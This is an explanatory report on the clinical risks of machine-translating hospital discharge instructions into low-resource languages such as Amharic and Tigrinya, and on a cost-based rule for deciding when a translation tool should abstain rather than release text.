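Severity needs its own scale because a small loss of information can be very dangerous. *Machine or Human?*, a study of a translation app for diabetes material, scored adequacy by how much of the original information a translation kept, with 75% getting 4 out of 5. A dosing instruction that lost only the drug's name could plausibly get that 4 for adequacy but a 1, "Dangerous to patient", on the study's separate severity scale.

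Nápoles and colleagues graded errors on a four-level scale, from clinically insignificant to highly significant. They adapted it from an older scale for interpreters and dropped the top grade, "potentially life threatening", because they found no errors that bad. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), physicians rated Google Translate's Chinese versions of emergency department instructions on a scale that included a life-threatening grade.

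Raters can still disagree about what counts as significant. In 13 recorded paediatric visits, Flores and colleagues judged that 63% of interpreting errors had a potential clinical consequence, according to the review *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*. The 7.1% that Nápoles and colleagues report excludes mildly significant errors. The visits were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the teams' different thresholds for significance. A hospital should therefore write down its threshold before raters start marking errors, and report each grade of severity separately.

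### Six kinds of error in Amharic and Tigrinya

Nigatu and colleagues used the five-grade scale to study Google Translate's output in Amharic and Tigrinya. For each language, they took 250 sentences of general health information from World Health Organization documents and 250 sentences of patient communication from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. A native speaker of each language judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical risk it carried. A physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings, and the team settled disagreements in weekly meetings.

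They sorted the errors into six categories.

| Category | English | Google Translate's version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | "antibiotic" | "insecticide" (Tigrinya) |
| Omission | "take oral amoxicillin 500mg twice daily, for 7 days" | The same instruction without the drug's name (Amharic) |
| Omission | "strict non-weight bearing" | "strict weight bearing" |
| Words with several meanings | "discharge", meaning release from hospital | Blood that flows out (Tigrinya) |
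| Word order and tense | "you required blood cell transfusion" | "you will require blood cell transfusion" |
| Figurative language | "aim to wean down this medication" | "aim to cut off breasts" (Amharic) |
| Measurement units | "5 pounds" | "5 kilograms" |

Under the data agreement, Nigatu and colleagues couldn't print the hospital's sentences, so they reworded them and replaced the drug names and doses. The omitted drug may therefore not have been amoxicillin, but the type of error is real.

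Medical terms caused most of the errors with a high or life-threatening risk. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because the missing words could be a negation, a drug name or a whole phrase that the patient needed. In contrast, omissions by the human interpreters whom Nápoles and colleagues studied, which made up 65% of their errors, were less often serious than substitutions and additions. A likely reason is that people in a conversation repeat themselves and ask questions, whereas a printed dosing line has few redundant words.

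The unit error could delay care, even though it looks minor. The original instruction was to alert the doctor if the patient's weight went above 5 pounds. The translation changed this to 5 kilograms, about 11 pounds, so a patient who followed it would wait until the figure was more than twice as high.

Patients are more likely to notice an absurd error than a plausible one. Google Translate turned "apply gauze dressing" into "wear gasoline cloth" in Amharic, and most people would probably ask someone what that meant. In Tigrinya, it often turned "fever" into "coughing" and "diarrhea" into "vomiting". Both mistranslations read like normal medical advice, so someone could watch for the wrong symptom without suspecting an error.

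Many of the term errors were also consistent. Google Translate turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide" in both the general health documents and the hospital sentences. Repetition could make a patient more confident in the wrong word, but it also makes the error easy to find with a short list of terms.

Rare words may be the most likely to be mistranslated. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested large language models on the Greek of Galen, an ancient physician. In a work on drugs, 43% of the translations were free of critical errors, compared with 87% in a more general work. The general work already had a published translation, which may have helped the models. But the critical errors clustered on technical terms that are rare or absent in surviving Greek literature, and the study suggests using word frequency to flag risky passages before an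 expert reads them. A hospital could try the same in Tigrinya by checking which of the medical terms it uses rarely appear in Tigrinya text.

An English term left in the translation is harder to judge. Nigatu and colleagues count it as an error, but medical Tagalog often uses English words, and the AI translations into Tagalog that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested kept 68% of the English medical terms. Raters need to know which English words the patients would understand.

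### What the error rates mean

Across the two languages, the translations did not correctly preserve the meaning of 46.6% of the patient communication sentences and 38.5% of the general information sentences. In each language, more than 17% of the patient communication mistranslations carried a high clinical risk. In Amharic, 7.75% of the patient communication mistranslations were life-threatening, while only one general information sentence had a life-threatening mistranslation.

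Nigatu and colleagues chose the sentences to show a wide range of errors, so these are not the rates for ordinary text. They translated and back-translated candidate sentences with Google Translate, and a program compared the results with the originals. They then drew sentences at random from bands of low, middle and high similarity. They also selected for sentences with many medical terms, the most frequent source of mistakes in a pilot.

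Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of ordinary sentences fall in the high band, 15% in the middle and 5% in the low band, and that 20%, 50% and 90% of the sentences in these bands are inadequate. Overall, 28% of ordinary sentences would be inadequate, but a sample with equal numbers from each band would give 53%. A hospital that uses such a sample to find more errors can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each band's rate by its share of ordinary sentences.

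The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the team selected both kinds of text in the same way. With 500 sentences of each kind, a gap of eight percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Good results on public health leaflets are therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle discharge pages.

Nigatu and colleagues could calculate a BLEU score only for the Amharic general information, because their other sentences had no human translation for comparison. The score was 47.82, which does not indicate danger. The professional translations that Anyaegbuna and colleagues back-translated scored between 43.9 and 55.8 against the original English. The comparison is loose because the texts and the direction of translation differ. Still, a score in the high forties is compatible both with professional work and with a test in which more than a third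 of the general information sentences were inadequate across the two languages.

Google Translate may have improved since then. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports a major upgrade on December 12, 2025, a month after Nigatu and colleagues presented their results. Google says the upgrade improves translation between English and nearly 20 languages, but Amharic and Tigrinya are not among the five it names. A hospital can't assume the "insecticide" error has been fixed until someone checks the current version.

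Other systems did no better than Google Translate at the time. In the team's pilot, Meta's NLLB produced many more high-risk and life-threatening errors in Amharic. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used words that don't exist in Amharic and translated "ticks" as an edition of a publication.

### Two attempted remedies

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial translation tool, but they can change the text they put into it. Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

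For the first, they asked Llama 4 Maverick, a large language model from Meta, to reword the English before Google Translate translated it. The instructions drew on medical translation guidelines, which recommend the active voice and advise against figurative language. The rewording fixed some ambiguous terms. Google Translate had turned "adhesion", a band of scar tissue, into "adhesives", but it translated the reworded "tissue bands" correctly. The model also converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. But it sometimes added details that weren't in the original. One sentence mentioned a "stump" without naming the limb, and the final translation referred to the remaining part of the patient's hand.

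The second remedy was to translate from English into Arabic and then from Arabic into Amharic or Tigrinya. Arabic is related to both languages and has far more data. In the pilot, only 6% of 50 randomly chosen hospital sentences were inadequate in Arabic. Going through Arabic helped with some words that have several meanings. For example, it corrected a sentence in which Google Translate had translated a disease that was "progressing" as one that was improving. Other sentences did not change. This method also produced more words that were wrongly spelled out by sound, perhaps because the tool was copying words it had already spelled out that way in Arabic.

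Both remedies increased the number of error-free translations, and rewording increased it more. In patient communication, rewording cut the share of high-risk translations by 3.6 percentage points in Amharic (about nine of 250 sentences), and translating through Arabic cut it by 6.8 points in Tigrinya (about 17 of 250). Life-threatening errors became less common but remained in patient communication in both languages.

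Neither remedy could supply a medical term that the tool lacked. With either one, the tool still translated "antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "insecticide". Nigatu and colleagues warn that clearer wording can make such an error more dangerous, because the patient then reads an unambiguous instruction to take insecticide. The remedies may be worth using on text that a qualified human translator will correct, but they don't make the output safe to release without that correction.

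A list of correct medical terms would address the cause more directly, and Nigatu and colleagues suggest building one and adding it to the training data. After any such change, the system needs to be tested again in every language. In *A human in the loop evaluation*, Greyling, Joubert and colleagues (2026) refined a system for translating medicine information into South African languages by letting it look up reference material and using human feedback. Precision improved by 40–45% in some languages, but results for isiXhosa became much worse, with a risk ratio of 10.3, which an average across the languages could have hidden.

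### What to test first

A few dozen well-chosen sentences can rule out a bad tool before a hospital pays raters to mark whole pages, but a tool that passes this test may still produce unsafe pages. Tools get medical terms wrong so consistently that one or two test sentences per term may be enough to expose the error. Whether a tool omits a word probably depends more on the surrounding sentence, so each drug name, dose and negation should appear in several test sentences.

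Much of the same content is dangerous when people translate it. The interpreters in the study by Flores and colleagues left out the dose, frequency and duration of antibiotics, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin in her child's ears to treat an ear infection. The test sentences should cover:

- Drug names, including general words such as "antibiotic".
- Doses, with both the amount and the frequency. NLLB turned "around the clock" into "every hour" in Amharic.
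- Negations, in pairs such as "take with food" and "do not take with food", to check that the two translations have opposite meanings.
- Units such as pounds and teaspoons. If the unit changes, the number has to change with it.
- Time limits, such as "for seven days" or "within 24 hours", and whether something has already happened or still has to.
- Warning signs, meaning each symptom that should bring the patient back and the instruction to return. Google Translate often turned "seizure" into "erosion" in Amharic.

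## Estimating the harm of giving no help

A translation tool with a high error rate may still do less harm than having no tool at all. To judge whether it does, a hospital needs to estimate how often patients are harmed when the tool abstains. That depends on what help they get instead, which can vary with the time of day. The same family might get a good interpreter at noon but only a page in English at midnight.

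### Finding the real fallback

A policy that promises every patient an interpreter is poor evidence that the mother will get one tonight. Staff can call the interpreting line at midnight, ask for Tigrinya and time the wait. They can also check a few months of records to see how many patients who needed an interpreter had one at discharge. Records rarely show when a cousin or a phone app translated instead, so someone should also call families a few days later, with an interpreter, and ask how they worked out what the page said.

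Without the tool, different patients will usually rely on different fallbacks. If a share p_i of patients uses fallback i, and a share h_i of those patients comes to harm, the overall rate of harm without the tool is the sum of p_i × h_i. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of families speak to an interpreter, 30% rely on a relative and 40% have only the English page, and that 2%, 6% and 15% of these groups, respectively, give the medicine wrongly. The overall rate is 0.6% + 1.8% + 6%, or 8.4%. Most of the harm falls on the families with only the English page, so the value of the tool depends heavily on the size of that group.

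A hospital can count the shares itself. The harm rates are much harder to measure, and published studies offer only rough guidance.

### Interpreters and late translations

Most patients who need a professional interpreter in an emergency department don't get one. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez et al., 2026) pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries and found that professionals interpreted in 29% of the visits that required it. The figure was 49% for children and 16% for adults, with no clear change between 1997 and 2025. The calculation left out patients who were known to have declined an interpreter or who saw a bilingual clinician, so those cases don't explain the low rate.

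The rate at any one hospital could be far from the average. Li and colleagues estimate that the rate in another emergency department could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 79%. Most of the studies came from single academic hospitals in the United States, and about a third covered only Spanish speakers, for whom interpreters are probably easiest to find.

Interpreters are also less likely to be present at discharge than during doctors' and nurses' assessments, according to four studies that followed visits step by step. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, a scoping review, describes a study in which 31% of discharge conversations took place without an interpreter. Only 70% of visits in that study included complete discharge teaching, and families with a professional interpreter were more likely to get it.

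A professional's written translation can arrive too late to matter. If it takes three days, the boy will be due six of his 14 doses before his mother can read how to give them. The warning about fast breathing may be most useful on the first night.

It is hard to find figures on how often hospitals supply written translations. Khoong's remark that most patients who need a translation receive English is an expert's judgement. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the written information for UK cancer patients as often English-only in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*. A hospital can get its own figure by checking a sample of its discharge pages.

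A form that patients can read helps them even when an interpreter is present. Hibbs and colleagues ran simulated consultations about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, with 91 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking adults in London. Everyone had a doctor and a professional interpreter, but participants were randomly assigned a consent form in English only or in both English and Bengali. Afterwards, 35% of those with the English form understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 60% of those with the bilingual form.

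This comparison is unusually good evidence of what patients lose without a text they can read, because the form was the only difference between the groups apart from chance. But a professional translated the Bengali text, so a machine translation might help less. The participants were also healthy volunteers, who may have paid more or less attention than cancer patients would.

### Relatives, English pages and phone translators

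Relatives and other untrained interpreters make more dangerous mistakes than professionals do. In a study from 2012, Flores and colleagues analysed 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* gives the results:

| Who interpreted | Visits | Share of errors with a potential clinical consequence |
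|---|---|---|
| A professional | 20 | 12% |
| An untrained person | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Professionals with more than 100 hours of training did much better than those with less (2% compared with 12%). Nearly a third of the untrained interpreters' errors involved "false fluency", using a wrong word or one that doesn't exist. Jue's translators also found invented words in machine translations, so untrained people and machines share this fault.

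The percentages don't show that having a relative interpret is worse than having no interpreter. They are shares of all errors, not rates of harm per visit, and a two-point gap across so few visits means little. A doctor who expects not to be understood may also say less, which leaves fewer warnings to mistranslate.

Another emergency department study, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, rated about half of all errors as important. It suggests that this figure is so much higher than 22% because of the makeup of the untrained groups. When only relatives are available, it recommends those who don't live with the patient, because they add less of their own when interpreting. On that advice, the mother's cousin would be a better choice than her husband.

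Sometimes the relative who interprets is a child. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* calls this language brokering and notes that it often involves an imbalance of power. According to the same review, before certification standards were introduced in the mid-1990s, professionals interpreted in only 15% of US medical encounters that needed language help, untrained people interpreted in 39%, and 46% had no help. The use of untrained interpreters has declined since then, but it was still common in some regions into the early 2010s.

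An English page is more useful if someone else at home can read it, and it still has some value if a neighbour can read it in the morning. In other countries, the choice may be among English and several local languages. In interviews for *Mobile Health Information and Decision Support System Architecture*, a health worker in urban Uganda described many mothers who understood neither English nor Luganda, the main local language there. Mothers at a rural hospital mostly preferred Samia or Lugwere. A hospital that counts a Luganda leaflet as help for all these mothers would underestimate the harm of giving no help.

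Nobody seems to have counted how many patients translate the English page with their own phones after discharge, so it is worth asking about in the follow-up calls.

Another part of the London experiment suggests how well a phone translation works. Hibbs and colleagues gave 121 people either a Google Translate or a professional Bengali translation of a myeloma booklet. Independent assessors found 11 critical errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. The machine version turned a line about medicine that kills as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction to the patient to kill them.

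Despite this, about the same share of readers understood the aim of the treatment, 16.4% with the machine version and 15% with the professional one. The versions may still differ in safety, because the test covered only one of the booklet's messages and the result is imprecise enough to allow a threefold difference in the odds in either direction. The low percentages suggest that this booklet, although written in simplified English, was hard to follow in any translation. No group received the English original, so the experiment can't show whether the machine version was better than no translation.

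### What happens to patients with a language barrier

Some of the harm to patients with a language barrier would happen even without the barrier. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* describes a study in which 54% of Spanish-speaking parents made dosing errors, compared with 25% of English-speaking parents. The language barrier could therefore account for at most 29 percentage points, and differences in income or schooling might explain part of that. Parents who received their discharge instructions in Spanish made no fewer errors, so translation alone may not eliminate the difference.

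The largest body of evidence concerns patients who return to hospital. *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits* (Chu, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined studies comparing patients with and without a language barrier. An odds ratio above 1 means patients with the barrier returned more often.

| Patients | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
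|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all studies | Readmission within 28 or 30 days | 1.11 | 1.04–1.18 |
| Adults, studies that verified interpreting | The same | 0.90 | 0.77–1.05 |
| Adults, studies that did not specify interpreting | The same | 1.14 | 1.06–1.22 |
| Adults | Emergency revisit within 30 days | 1.07 | 1.00–1.15 |
| Children | Emergency revisit within 72 hours | 1.12 | 1.05–1.19 |
| Children | Emergency revisit within 7 days | 1.02 | 1.01–1.03 |

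These differences are small. If 15 of every 100 adults normally return, an odds ratio of 1.11 means that between 16 and 17 of every 100 with a language barrier return. Researchers found no excess where they verified interpreting. This is encouraging, but it comes from only four studies, and hospitals that keep track of interpreting may be better run in other ways.

Return visits are also an awkward measure of this harm, because failures of communication can add visits or prevent them, and the two effects cancel out in the count. A mother who can't read the instructions might bring her son back for a harmless symptom, or she might keep him at home when he starts to breathe fast.

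Several studies found little or no difference in outcomes. In *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*, a systematic review, most studies found no link between limited English proficiency and readmission after surgery, and only one of five found more complications. *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* found no notable link between primary language and deaths in hospital, emergency visits, readmissions or complications. One plausible reason is that hospital staff carry out most of the treatment for a hip fracture, whereas a course of antibiotics at home depends on what the parent understood.

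Other studies were too small to settle the question. *Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* looked at 2,783 calls to a children's hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. Adverse events followed 9% of the calls for patients who used a language other than English and 7% of the other calls. The study found no association, but it could reliably detect only a gap of 4.2 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a real difference.

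The strongest sign of preventable injury comes from *Language-Related Safety Disparities Following a Health Literacy-Informed Rounds Intervention* (Yin, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,666 children in seven hospitals. It found that medical errors harmed 18.8% of children whose parents were most comfortable in a language other than English, compared with 7.6% of the others. After the hospitals changed how doctors and nurses talked with families on rounds, the figures fell to 6.4% and 5.3%.

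If better communication caused that fall, much of the original harm was avoidable. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and the percentages correspond to only about 13 of 69 children before the change and 5 of 78 after. The programme also changed conversations on the ward, so the result doesn't show how much a translated page alone would help.

A language barrier could cause injury by keeping parents quiet. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2022), families with limited English proficiency were a quarter as likely as others to say they would freely speak up about something that might harm their child. When such a family says nothing about a confusing page, staff shouldn't assume the family understood it.

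A language barrier may harm patients even before they reach a hospital. *Physician–Patient Language Discordance and Poor Health Outcomes* includes an Australian study of heart attacks. Patients who did not share a language with their doctors waited 281 minutes from their first symptoms to treatment of the blocked artery, compared with 203 minutes for the others. The time from arrival to treatment was nearly equal, at 71 and 68 minutes. The delay before arrival might have other causes, such as distance from the hospital. But if patients recognised the warning signs too late or hesitated to call for help, hospital interpreters couldn't have prevented it.

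Surveys can reach some of the people who never come to a hospital. Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Barriers in Health Care*, report a 2023 survey of 6,292 US adults by KFF, a health policy organisation. Among those with limited English proficiency, 86% had had a health care visit in the past three years, compared with 95% of other adults. They also reported specific difficulties because of language:

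- 30% had trouble understanding a provider's instructions.
- 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it.
- 25% had trouble making an appointment.

Language only partly explains the missing visits, since 33% of this group had no health insurance, compared with 7% of the others. The answers also don't show how many people gave up on care because of the difficulty. KFF offered its survey only in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, so someone who speaks only Tigrinya could not have taken part. *Limited English proficiency tied to worse access to health care* (Medical Xpress, 2022) describes a separate study, which found that limited English proficiency doubled the odds of being overdue for a blood pressure check, after adjusting for other factors.

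### Trials that compare AI help with no AI help

The most useful experiment for the nurse would be to give randomly chosen families a machine-translated page and the others the usual fallback, then track the patients' health. No published trial appears to have done this in a less-resourced language.

The closest study is a small pilot of Spanish translation, *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026). In its first phase, 22 emergency patients received routine discharge instructions. In the second, 43 patients also received an immediate translation by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a Spanish-speaking physician checked each translation within 24 hours. The physician found one clinically significant error, an ambiguous translation of "driving".

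The researchers later interviewed 13 patients from the first phase and 30 from the second, and scored their understanding of seven topics. Both groups did well on six of these, such as the diagnosis and prescriptions, and the translation made no significant difference. The median score for understanding when to return to hospital was 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, on a four-point scale.

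The result is encouraging because that topic matters most for the mother in the example, but it is weak evidence. The two groups were not randomly chosen, and many patients could not be interviewed. With seven comparisons, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.007, and this one was 0.009. The high scores on the other topics suggest that these Spanish speakers had a better fallback than a Tigrinya speaker is likely to have.

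Larger trials in Africa have tested health assistants. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. Half the facilities invited women to join PROMPTS, a service that sends text messages in English or Swahili. Women can also send questions to a helpdesk, where software sorts them by urgency, answers about 86% automatically and passes the rest to trained staff. The other facilities did not systematically offer the service.

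Women at the PROMPTS facilities scored 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine visits, newborn care and the content of care after birth. A gain of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, and it was too small to detect changes in illness or death. The trial tested the whole package, so the AI's share of the gain is unknown.

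Two other Kenyan studies measured patients' outcomes, but the AI advised clinicians rather than translating for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without a large language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant after adjustment, and the researchers found no sign of harm. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with such a tool made fewer errors, but their patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

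These results show that errors and injuries can be only loosely connected. Patients recover despite some errors, and someone catches others in time. A translation tool's rate of clinically impactful errors therefore probably overstates the number of patients it would injure. For the same reason, a translation that improves understanding won't necessarily improve health.

Evidence on health from elsewhere is even thinner. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish chatbot that did not significantly outperform a children's book club, but with 30 women the trial could have missed a real benefit. *Designing conversational intelligence*, a review of 15 studies of chatbots for pregnant women and their partners, highlights how acceptable users found the chatbots, with average scores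 of 85–94%, but people can like a chatbot without being able to detect its mistakes.

In South Asia, the best result so far comes from a service run by people, Noora Health's support team, which answers families' questions by phone message in India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. According to Stanford University's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*, a randomised trial found that the programme improved the care of mothers and newborns at six weeks. Its 20 staff handle about 10,000 messages a day in eight languages, or roughly one a minute each over an eight-hour shift. Noora Health wants to use generative AI to cope with the demand, but the trial did not test how well that would work.

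More evidence may come from three studies, but the publications cited here describe only their designs. *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India* sets out a plan to test whether a chatbot increases the use of maternal care. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a telephone assistant for health workers without an internet connection. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025), Menon, Shimelash and colleagues plan to use recorded consultations in Rwanda to see whether AI could help community health workers.

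### Costs beyond a single visit

Some harms of giving no help build up over years, and most of the support for them comes from argument rather than measurement. A person who gets a page they can't read at every visit may stop asking for one they can, or stop coming. Interviews support the idea that people stop asking. In *Communication in the neonatal ICU for Spanish speaking parents*, parents described keeping quiet about words they didn't understand because they were ashamed. No study in this report follows people long enough to show whether repeated exclusion keeps them away from care. The same concern applies when an organisation withdraws a service that people rely on, as the US National Weather Service did when it paused translated warnings in 2025.

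Researchers have measured only part of the harm of relying on relatives to interpret. Flores and colleagues counted interpreting errors, but not the school a child misses to interpret for a parent, or what a patient leaves out because a son is listening. *Beyond translation* argues that poor AI interpretation could push families to rely on children or community members. A hospital therefore can't assume that AI help will reduce this dependence regardless of its quality.

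Several fallbacks reduce the patient's privacy. A cousin who reads the page learns the diagnosis, and in a small community other people may hear of it. A free app may send the page to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. None of the studies above measured how often these risks lead to harm.

Many language advocates worry that abstaining perpetuates itself. If a tool abstains in a language because its answers are unreliable, nobody uses it in that language. Developers then receive no questions or corrections from speakers, so the tool doesn't improve and keeps abstaining.

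Researchers have documented parts of this cycle. *Narrative Review of Emergency Medicine Clinical Research Examining Exclusion by Language* (Curt, Kahn-Boesel and colleagues, 2025) found that 163 of 281 US studies (58%) excluded patients who preferred a language other than English. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response* describes a health chatbot in Malawi that worked only in Chichewa and English, so it could learn nothing from people who write in other languages. In Seattle, the vendor had not enabled extra training for Somali, the language in which the tool did worst.

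The claim that use would break the cycle is much less certain. Extra training in Seattle improved performance in only one of the three languages that received it. *Usability and Usefulness of SMS-Based Artificial Intelligence Intervention (Mwana) on Breastfeeding Outcomes* describes a messaging service in Lagos that still handled complex or unusual questions poorly after training on 7,000 queries. Its developers reasonably expect more data to help, but this is untested there. Usage data from translation also has a gap, because a reader who can't check the original can't tell the developer which word was wrong.

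A corrected translation is far more useful for training. If a qualified human translator fixes the Tigrinya page in the morning, the hospital has a matching pair of medical texts, which are very scarce in Tigrinya. It could share such pairs with a developer after removing personal details. The cycle is therefore a better argument for paying translators and keeping their corrections than for releasing unchecked pages.

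Hospitals can also record what happens after each abstention. The tool can log the language, the hour and the type of text, and the nurse can add what the family received instead. After a few months, the hospital would know what share of abstentions led to each fallback, and which languages most need a translator at night.

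## Setting the error rate at which to abstain

A hospital that knows how often a translation tool makes dangerous errors, and roughly how much harm patients suffer without the tool, can work out a limit for the error rate. Below that limit, releasing a translation does less harm on average than withholding it. The limit differs between hospitals, and even between shifts, because it depends on what other help is available and on how many errors someone catches in time.

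### Chow's rule

The calculation comes from pattern recognition, in which a program called a classifier sorts inputs, such as scanned letters, into categories. If a letter is smudged, the classifier can guess, or it can reject the letter and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when it should reject.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe the choice with three costs: C_c for a correct answer, C_r for a rejection and C_e for an error. If the classifier has probability p of being right about a case, the rule takes three steps:

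1. Answering has an expected cost of p × C_c + (1 − p) × C_e.
2. Rejecting costs C_r, whatever the right answer is.
3. The classifier should reject the case if answering has the higher expected cost.

Researchers usually set the penalty for a correct answer at 0 and for an error at 1, so the classifier should reject when its probability of error, 1 − p, is greater than the penalty for rejecting, C_r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, at which the classifier answers only if it is more than 80% sure. When it is exactly 80% sure, it is wrong one time in five. Rejecting five such cases adds a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1 and prevents one error on average, which also carries a penalty of 1, so moving the threshold in either direction gains nothing.

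The classifier doesn't need an exact value of p, because in this example it would answer at either 88% or 96% confidence. For the same reason, a hospital only has to find out whether a tool's error rate is above or below the limit.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar rule for testing language models. The test states a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one earns, so answering with less confidence than that lowers the expected score. The paper says the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. That is a fair point about a general test, but a hospital knows what it will use the tool for and can learn something about its patients.

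Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is right only if the probabilities are true, which a model's own estimates often aren't. They also note that researchers typically treat the penalty for abstaining as constant, although it may vary. For a hospital, it varies with what other help each family has.

### Adapting the rule to translated instructions

For a translated text, the hospital needs four quantities:

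- q is the chance that the text has a clinically impactful error.
- d is the share of such errors that someone catches before anyone acts on them.
- H is the average harm of an uncaught error.
- A is the expected harm of the fallback.

If the hospital releases the text, the text has a chance q of being flawed, and a flaw has a chance 1 − d of going uncaught, so the expected harm is q(1 − d)H. If the tool abstains, the expected harm is A. The hospital should therefore release the text if q(1 − d)H is less than A, which makes the error limit A divided by (1 − d)H.

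Only the ratio of A to H matters, so we can set H at 1 and express A as a fraction of it. Suppose that 8.4% of families give a medicine wrongly without the tool, as in the invented example in the previous section, and that one in five uncaught errors leads to the same mistake. Then A is 0.084/0.20, or 0.42. The error rate and A have to cover the same amount of text, so a hospital that uses the error rate for one section of a page also needs to estimate the harm of going without one section.

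The formula assigns no harm to a caught error, which is reasonable if the person who catches it also corrects it. If they only discard the translation, the family is left with the fallback, and the expected harm of using the tool rises to q(1 − d)H + qdA. The difference is large when the tool is wrong most of the time.

### A worked example

This example uses the error rates that Martos and colleagues measured in Seattle for sections of discharge instructions, and sets H = 1. In a hospital with a poor fallback, A is set to 0.30, meaning that going without a section does 30% as much harm on average as an uncaught error. In a hospital with a telephone interpreter, A is set to 0.10. The error rates are measurements of one product. A, H and d are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works, and no study cited here has measured them on this scale.

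The table shows what share of the errors someone would have to catch before the hospital should release the translation.

| Language | Flawed sections | Share to catch, A = 0.30 | Share to catch, A = 0.10 | Share to catch, A = 0.30, if caught errors are only discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | None | None | None |
| Vietnamese | 41% | Over 27% | Over 76% | Over 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | Over 42% | Over 81% | Over 60% |
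| Somali | 92% | Over 67% | Over 89% | Over 96% |

If a bilingual nurse catches and corrects half of the errors in Vietnamese, the expected harm of releasing a section is 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.21. The hospital with the poor fallback should then release it, and the hospital with the interpreter should not, even though the text and the error rate are the same. A hospital whose interpreters go home at six should use a different A for each shift, because an average could give the wrong answer.

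The results for Spanish and Somali hardly depend on the assumptions. Unchecked Spanish text passes even at the lower value of A. Unchecked Somali text would pass only if A were above 0.92, which means going without a section would have to be nearly as harmful as acting on an uncaught error in it, and few fallbacks can be that bad. It makes sense for the hospital to focus on estimating A and d for Vietnamese and Chinese, where the estimates could change the decision.

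The catch rate d is probably the easiest value to overestimate. If nobody bilingual will see the page, people will catch few errors except absurd ones, so the hospital should set d close to zero.

For the Tigrinya page, q is still unknown. With A at 0.30 and no checking, the limit is 30% of sections. A small test could be enough if the tool's error rate is far from that limit. For example, if raters found clinically impactful errors in 25 of 50 sections, the true rate would probably be between 36% and 64%, and even 36% is above the limit. If the error rate is just below the limit, showing that the tool is safe enough takes a larger sample of text.

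### Rare deaths and the duty not to cause harm

One objection is that a tool could pass because most of its errors are minor, even if a few could kill. The hospital can largely address this by calculating the expected harm for each grade of severity separately and adding the results. In an invented example, seven of every 100 Spanish sections contain an error. Six of the errors would only delay care, with a harm of 1 each, and one could kill, with a harm of 50. The expected harm of unchecked text is then 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56, which is above A = 0.30, so the translation fails. It passed when every error had a harm of 1, because the expected harm was only 0.07.

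The hospital needs to count the harm from the fallback in the same way. A child can also die because his mother couldn't read the warning about fast breathing, so an estimate of A that counts only confusion and inconvenience is too low. If the hospital gives deaths heavy weight on only one side of the comparison, it will always reach the same decision.

Severity weights don't help with errors the test never found. If one section in 1,000 has a lethal error, a test of 148 sections has about an 86% chance of including no such section. The hospital can look for these errors with sentences written to expose them, and can separately require that a single life-threatening failure block approval. The fallback's rare failures are just as hard to find.

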